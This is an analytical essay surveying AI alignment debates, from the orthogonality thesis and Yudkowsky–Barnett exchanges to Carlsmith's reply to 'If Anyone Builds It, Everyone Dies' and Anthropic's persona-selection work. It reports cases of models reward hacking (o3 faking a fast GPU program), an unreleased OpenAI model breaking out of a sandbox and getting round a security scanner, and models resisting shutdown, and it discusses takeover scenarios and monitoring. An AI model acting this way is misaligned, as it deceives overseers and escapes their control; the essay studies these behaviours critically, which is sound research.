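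The answer depends a lot on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a system can be intelligent and still have a foolish goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't mind pain that will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning for all his agony to fall on Tuesdays.

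A machine clever enough to discover what is right might still not be moved to act on it, though a critic might argue otherwise. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a stronger desire that outweighs them, or it might plan extremely well without ever forming those beliefs.

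The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't tell us how easy any of them would be to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for using this claim about possibility to make hostile AI seem likely. The criticism is fair, and arguments from the huge number of possible minds have the same weakness. But possibility is enough to answer Loosemore, since he called the dangerous machine incoherent.

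### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The standard argument that AI threatens humanity's survival combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that machines far more intelligent than people could escape our control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows. They think the premise about control refers to general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People have general intelligence, and they sometimes reconsider their goals, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that winning isn't the point.

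Müller and Cannon then ask whether instrumental intelligence alone could make a machine dangerous. They imagine a program whose goal is to win at the board game Go. To threaten anyone, it has to think about more than the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They see no reason why a machine capable of these thoughts couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

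The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could consider this thought and would reject it, because it would judge any new goal by its present one. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its goal.

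He allows for exceptions. In one, a stronger AI system promises the first machine 10^17 paperclips if it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine changes its goal because that produces more paperclips.

Häggström's reply works for a machine that judges everything by one goal, including the goal itself. He thinks it is debatable whether people have final goals at all, and Bostrom accepts that people often let their values drift. A language model learns from the writing of many such people, and nobody writes a final goal into it, so it may also lack a single final goal. Reflection might then change its goals, though not necessarily for the better.

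Häggström also leaves open whether some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, in which case a machine might discover them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and that a machine with these insights might not act on them. Müller and Cannon accept that moral insight without moral motivation is conceivable, but they think anyone who relies on it needs to argue for it. There is some evidence for it in people, who often know what they ought to do and don't do it.

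### Did language models settle the question?

In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is in a burning building has a device that can bring about any outcome its owner specifies. The owner asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The building explodes and flings her body into the air. Every correction to the wish leaves something else unspecified, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality.

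GPT-4 would have known that the owner wanted the mother alive. Barnett accepted that MIRI's researchers had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. But he thought they had described two hard problems: specifying a standard that ranks outcomes roughly as a person would, and making a machine pursue it. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions, so developers could use those answers as a rough version of the standard. Barnett argued that MIRI should therefore consider the whole problem easier than it had seemed.

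Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In May 2024 he added a note to the parable explaining that it was about how much one has to get into a machine's preferences, not what the machine can predict.

Another reply to Barnett compared GPT-4 to a stranger on the telephone. It is easy to write a program that dials a random number and asks whoever answers what is good, but that program wouldn't solve the problem. Barnett's defenders objected that a stranger knows little about the decision and thinks too slowly to advise on every step, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

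Barnett's point weakens Bensinger's argument about timing. Pretraining gives a model a working grasp of phrases like "what I mean" before developers train it to complete tasks, so developers can refer to a concept the model already has. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceding that the two of them hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early. But developers still have to make the concept determine what the model does.

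Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the open question was whether more powerful ones would keep doing so under pressure. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters. Another participant in the discussion asked how anyone could tell that a model only predicts what people want and doesn't also want it. A year later, Barnett restated his case more simply, writing that language models usually do what their users intend.

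### When a model knows that its shortcut is unwanted

The exceptions to Barnett's "usually" are a good place to look for evidence. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already computed the right answer to check the program's output. o3's program found that answer and returned it. It also turned off a setting that the timer depended on, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

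METR contrasts this with the boat that circled a lagoon for points. The system steering the boat had no general knowledge of what races are for, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating. o3 could recognise the problem and cheated anyway, as Bensinger's side would expect.

An answer afterwards doesn't prove that o3 had considered the user's wishes while it worked, since the question may prompt a model to look for a fault. But other evidence shows that o3 knew it was taking a shortcut. Its comments in the program described a special route used only when it detected the scorer. METR also built a classifier to look for reward hacking in a sample of 2,752 of its earlier queries to o3. METR then read the reasoning in the most suspicious cases and found that o3 had been thinking about such shortcuts.

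If a misunderstanding were the whole cause, METR's requests not to cheat should have stopped the behaviour, but they made little difference.

On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently answered that its shortcut did fit the user's intention. METR suggests that models may treat some tests as games in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios and found that small prompt changes strongly affected how often the models took shortcuts. Some apparent indifference may therefore depend on how a model interprets what the user allows.

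Other cases involve both failures or are ambiguous. In one METR task, o3 often assumed it had access to the answers to some programming problems and wrote code to read them, but no answers were available. It had misunderstood its situation and was also trying to cheat. In another task, models used operations that the instructions prohibited, and METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

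OpenAI faced a similar question in 2026 about an unreleased model that it had trained to work for long periods without giving up. According to a company report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the project's instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model chose GitHub and spent an hour finding a way out of the closed environment that blocked it. Confusion over the conflicting instructions could explain that choice, but not why the model broke through a barrier. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model as it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. It found a way round the scanner and told the user that it was doing so.

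Among other remedies, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better. thezvi doubts that forgetting was the problem and thinks the model's goals overrode its instructions. OpenAI also replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. That is evidence that the monitoring works, but it doesn't explain why the model attempted those actions. A better way to test whether forgetting was the cause would be to remind the model of the rule just before it acts, then count how often it still breaks the rule.

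Even that test works only if a model's beliefs are separate from its goals. The biased reasoning that Anthropic found in the break-ins suggests that they may not be.

### Which failures does each side explain?

Misunderstanding is the better explanation when a system lacks a fact or meets a case unlike those it learned from. Examples include the agent that mistakes a polite customer for a satisfied one, and the models that predict people will gamble more consistently than they do. Loosemore's side is right that such errors should become rarer as systems improve. They won't disappear, because a model can be right about what people usually mean and still be wrong about an unusual person.

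Misunderstanding does not explain why a model takes shortcuts that it describes as unwanted. METR notes that its tests probably resemble training for high scores more than training to follow instructions. A model could therefore learn what people want from one part of its training and how to behave on scored tasks from another.

The people who tried METR's tasks also knew what METR wanted, and they earned more for higher scores. METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models do, although a few used simpler tricks, such as starting the clock late.

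The manager of the complaints inbox could test whether the agent misunderstands customers or does not care about them. He could tell it that a customer who writes a polite thank-you may still be angry, and that it must not close her file until her oven works. If the agent had misread her, it should now keep the file open. If it repeats the rule correctly in its notes but closes the file anyway, a clearer explanation is unlikely to help.

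## Does a safe AI system need human-like motives?

If an AI system can know what people want and still not act on it, it also needs suitable motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current training methods produce alien motives, and that a powerful enough system with such motives would kill everyone. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that a system with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

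Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it uses concepts that people share. By this definition, an AI system that cared only about making paperclips would have a human-like motive, as long as it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. Other writers use "human-like" to mean drives that people have, such as affection, ambition or resentment.

### The alien-motives argument

The book's central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Carlsmith breaks the argument for this into three premises:

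- Current training methods give a system a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward.
- What such a system wants most is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
- A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it wants most.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave our taste for rich food as an example of a small mismatch that new technology made large. He expects the same to happen with AI systems that are helpful today.

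Today's models behave strangely mostly in unusual situations, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the book's online supplement, that a superintelligence would always be in unusual situations because it would have options that nobody has had before. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to be extreme. In the repair firm described earlier, for example, the AI system scored highest by cutting the hours spent on ovens to zero.

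Writers on AI call the underlying idea the fragility of value. A slightly wrong standard may rank familiar options much as the right one does, but a system that searches a vastly larger set will find options that the two standards rank differently. The option that scores highest by the wrong standard may then be no better for us than one picked at random. Yudkowsky doesn't expect developers to come even that close. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says an AI will likely end up with goals that roughly fit in training but are best satisfied by something very different outside it, rather than with values that include love and happiness but leave out music.

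Carlsmith accepts that nearly any imperfect long-term goal would be disastrous if a system pursued it hard enough, but he thinks the theory needs more work because the same reasoning seems to predict that two people with slightly different values would each ruin the world for the other. He also mentions an exception for systems that care at least a little about how things go by other people's standards. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unlikely that an AI would care about us even a little.

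### The actress and the drunks

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up human motives along with human concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*. They imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse one drunk with another.

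People can predict what an angry friend will do by feeling a little angry themselves, but only because the friend's brain works like theirs. A language model starts out nothing like the people it predicts, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to use some other method. They conclude that even a model trained only on kind things people have written would merely be imitating kindness.

The actress analogy is good evidence that predicting a feeling doesn't require having it. It is less helpful for explaining where a model's own motives come from, because the actress had a personality before she walked into the bar. A network has none before training, so its motives have to come from what it learns.

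### Carlsmith's reply to the premises

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, is unsure that training produces a tangle of alien motives. Models learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean during pretraining, before developers reward them for being either. By contrast, evolution couldn't make our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith thinks that learning human concepts early makes it more likely, though not certain, that those concepts will shape a model's motives.

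He also complains that pessimists count a chatbot's bizarre behaviour in a new situation as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. A reader replied under the essay that good behaviour is weak evidence, because a system that cared only about reward would also behave well until it could escape control.

Both points can be right. Suppose a model behaves well in a new situation with probability 95% if alignment is easy and 80% if it is hard. Good behaviour then favours "easy" by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, while bad behaviour favours "hard" by 20 to 5, or 4 to 1, so it takes about eight good cases to offset one bad one. If the two probabilities of good behaviour were nearly equal, as the reader thinks they are for a clever system under tight control, each good case would provide almost no evidence that alignment is easy.

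Carlsmith adds that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly had reasons a person can follow, such as finishing a task or staying in character. As of late 2025, he had not seen a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal of its own. The Claude break-ins of 2026 don't seem to be such a case either, since those models were trying to finish a test.

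Whether strange motives would lead to a takeover is also open to question. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning it could always be satisfied slightly more by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that such a system might still decide against seizing power, because its decision also depends on how satisfied it is with its permitted options, how averse it is to the forbidden ones, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. One open-ended preference would be decisive only if the system gave up almost nothing by taking over. That could be true of a superintelligence, but Carlsmith is mainly concerned with less powerful systems, which he hopes will help with safety research.

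### Refusing instead of optimising

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of safe AI. A sovereign AI has goals so good that people could let it run the future without ever correcting it. A corrigible AI has imperfect goals but doesn't take over, and the word usually also means that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Carlsmith wants something close to a corrigible AI, one that follows instructions and refuses dangerous options. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares also consider corrigibility the better near-term aim, but they think the attempt will fail.

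The motive Carlsmith wants applies to actions rather than outcomes. Someone with a strict rule against lying considers whether the statement they are about to make is a lie, not how to minimise the total number of lies. They might refuse to lie today even if that meant telling five lies later. An AI with this attitude to instructions would obey an order to shut down, whereas one that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist.

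Carlsmith argues that a safe AI system's motives can be somewhat alien, and he compares them to an image classifier's concepts. Classifiers recognise cats in a partly non-human way, as adversarial examples show, but they are still reliable enough to use on unfamiliar photographs. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Two people's ideas of honesty also differ slightly, and we can reasonably trust both people.

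Carlsmith thinks an AI needs a less exact concept of a cat to recognise one than to produce the most cat-like image possible. Suppose a classifier misjudges one picture in 1,000, so it is rarely wrong about a picture chosen at random. If a program searches a million pictures for the highest cat score, the classifier will misjudge about 1,000 of them, and the search will pick a wrong one if any of those outscores every real cat. He expects refusing dangerous actions to be more like recognising cats than like searching for the most cat-like image.

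### Ways round a rule

The comparison is weaker when a system also has a goal. Companies will want AI that can make money over several years, and every rule it must obey makes that harder. Carlsmith admits that a system may therefore find the nearest permitted way around a rule. A system taught not to lie, for example, may find a way to take control without lying. The complaints agent, forbidden to close unsolved files, might move them to a folder that the manager never counts, much as the Qwen agents tried to get around the ban on certain commands.

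In such cases the system's planning works like the search for the highest cat score, because it favours useful plans that the rule wrongly allows. Suppose a system recognises each dangerous plan 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. If 1,000 dangerous plans would serve its goal, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With only 20 dangerous plans, the chance is about 2%. If the system does miss one, and dangerous plans work better than safe ones, it will choose a plan that it missed.

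Carlsmith wants to restrict what a system can do as well as shape its motives, and his argument is much stronger where such restrictions work.

The strength of the rule matters too, because a large enough gain will outweigh a rule that is too weak, while one that is too strong may make the system too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith also warns against relying on a system's uncertainty about what people want, as the off-switch game does, because the system may stop deferring to them once it is sure.

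He concedes that alien motives make this harder, because people can't easily predict how a strange concept will apply to a new case. His argument also doesn't rule out a system that fakes good behaviour. He calls relying on such systems "extremely scary" and wants researchers to find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Readers who defended the book raised two further objections. One argued that people keep moral rules largely because they want to think of themselves as good, whereas developers will mostly reward an AI for results. The AI would then follow the rules only superficially, and its planning would still treat an order to stop as an obstacle. This reader wanted developers to make keeping people in control the AI's goal itself. Another reader noted that the book is about *anyone* building superintelligence, and that obedient systems at careful companies might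 not stop a careless company from building a dangerous one.

Carlsmith replies to the claim that a superintelligence would always be in unfamiliar situations by arguing that developers might avoid a sudden leap in ability. They could increase a system's abilities only where it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it again at its new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work, so that the system couldn't tell which cases they would check. This depends on whether developers can judge work that may be beyond them, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

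### Would human drives be safer?

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI probably can too. The essay is about a hypothetical AI that works like a brain, and it describes writing code for good social motives as an unsolved problem.

But people also seek power, hold grudges and resist being killed or brainwashed. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from human traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, not from unpredictable alien drives.

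An AI model might portray the Assistant as believing that people have mistreated it, and the Assistant might then sabotage its developer in revenge. Training the Assistant to deny having emotions could backfire if the model learns to portray the Assistant as lying.

Marks and colleagues want AI to have some traits that are rare in people and in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off, modified or left without a lasting memory. They suggest adding stories about AI characters with these traits to the training data. If they are right, a safe AI would need some motives that hardly any human has.

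### Are models human-like characters?

Models sometimes talk as if they were people. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They think it took this answer from stories about AI, because nothing in its later training would plausibly have encouraged it.

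Training experiments are stronger evidence. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training models on stories about human characters could transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant, although the stories gave no direct evidence of what the Assistant was like. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used pretraining-style documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, which eliminated the broad misalignment that came from reward hacking.

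Other results fit this account less well. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that some models trained on harmful data behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved just as harmfully but described themselves as aligned. The subject of the training data determined which happened, for unknown reasons. This doesn't refute the account, since a human character can be a hypocrite, but it makes asking a model about its character an unreliable test.

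Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask for help with a dice puzzle, and if it landed tails, for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In variants of the test, the version of the model before its later training gave each outcome about even odds.

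The coin flip's result was part of the user's message, so the model's preference affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. The underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other text the model generates.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has aims apart from those of the Assistant character. It may be an alien creature that plays the Assistant and could stop, or it may be more like an operating system, which runs the character and has no aims itself. They note that game-playing programs have learned to pursue goals from scratch through reinforcement learning, so heavier use of it may make models less like characters. Their impression was that describing models as characters worked about as well after developers greatly expanded this kind of training in 2025 as it had before.

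### Does likeness help a system learn values?

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a system learns people's values more safely if it groups things as people do. They wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Half of the 400 participants rated how similar pairs of actions were, and the other half each rated the actions on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and loyalty.

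A simple program then chose actions and learned from the ratings. It had 1,000 turns with 25 of the actions, then a test on the other 25 without feedback. Its only information about how the actions were related was a set of similarity judgements, which the researchers took from each of 20 language models in turn.

The program usually did better when the language model's judgements were closer to people's. For morality, the correlation between this similarity and the program's average score was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. Similarity did not help the program predict which new actions people would find difficult, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

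The researchers also compared human similarity judgements with a deliberately useless measure, how similar the descriptions were in length. The table shows the results for morality, where bad actions are those that people rated below 50 out of 100.

| Similarity based on | Average score while learning | Bad actions in 1,000 turns | Average score on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
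| People's judgements | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of description | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |

Wynn and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests that errors grow gradually as a system becomes less like people, which fits Carlsmith's view better than the idea that small differences are disastrous. But the program chose from only ten actions at a time and couldn't invent new ones, so it never searched hard enough to test value fragility. Because it was also designed to seek high ratings, the experiment is evidence about how easily a system learns what people value, but not about whether it will care about those things.

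The benefit was much smaller when nine chat models chose the actions themselves. The correlation was 0.10 with the average score and −0.16 with the number of immoral actions. Most models averaged less than one immoral action, so they had little room to improve. The ratings also came only from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

### What would count as evidence for each side?

Carlsmith suggests training a system to choose options that fit its instructions in one range of situations, then testing it in others. Mostly harmless mistakes that increased slowly as the situations became less familiar would support his view. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if the system reliably refused dangerous options until one became both useful and achievable, and then took it.

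The tests that followed the 2026 break-ins gave mixed evidence on whether a safe AI system needs human-like motives. Opus 4.7 always obeyed an operator's ban, but Mythos 5 often went ahead with attacks that it had agreed were harmful.

If an AI system secretly pursued a lasting aim that no instruction, reward or human character could explain, that would be strong evidence of alien motives. Good behaviour would be more convincing if tools that read a model's internal activity showed that it refused harmful actions for the same reasons whether or not it believed it would be caught.

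If the character account is right, what we know about the Assistant's personality should help us predict its behaviour in new settings. Behaviour unlike that of any character in the training text would count against the account, especially if such behaviour became more common as developers used more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues attribute some strange mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a model's limited skill at portraying the character. Unless they specify in advance which mistakes they will explain this way, the account will be very hard to disprove.
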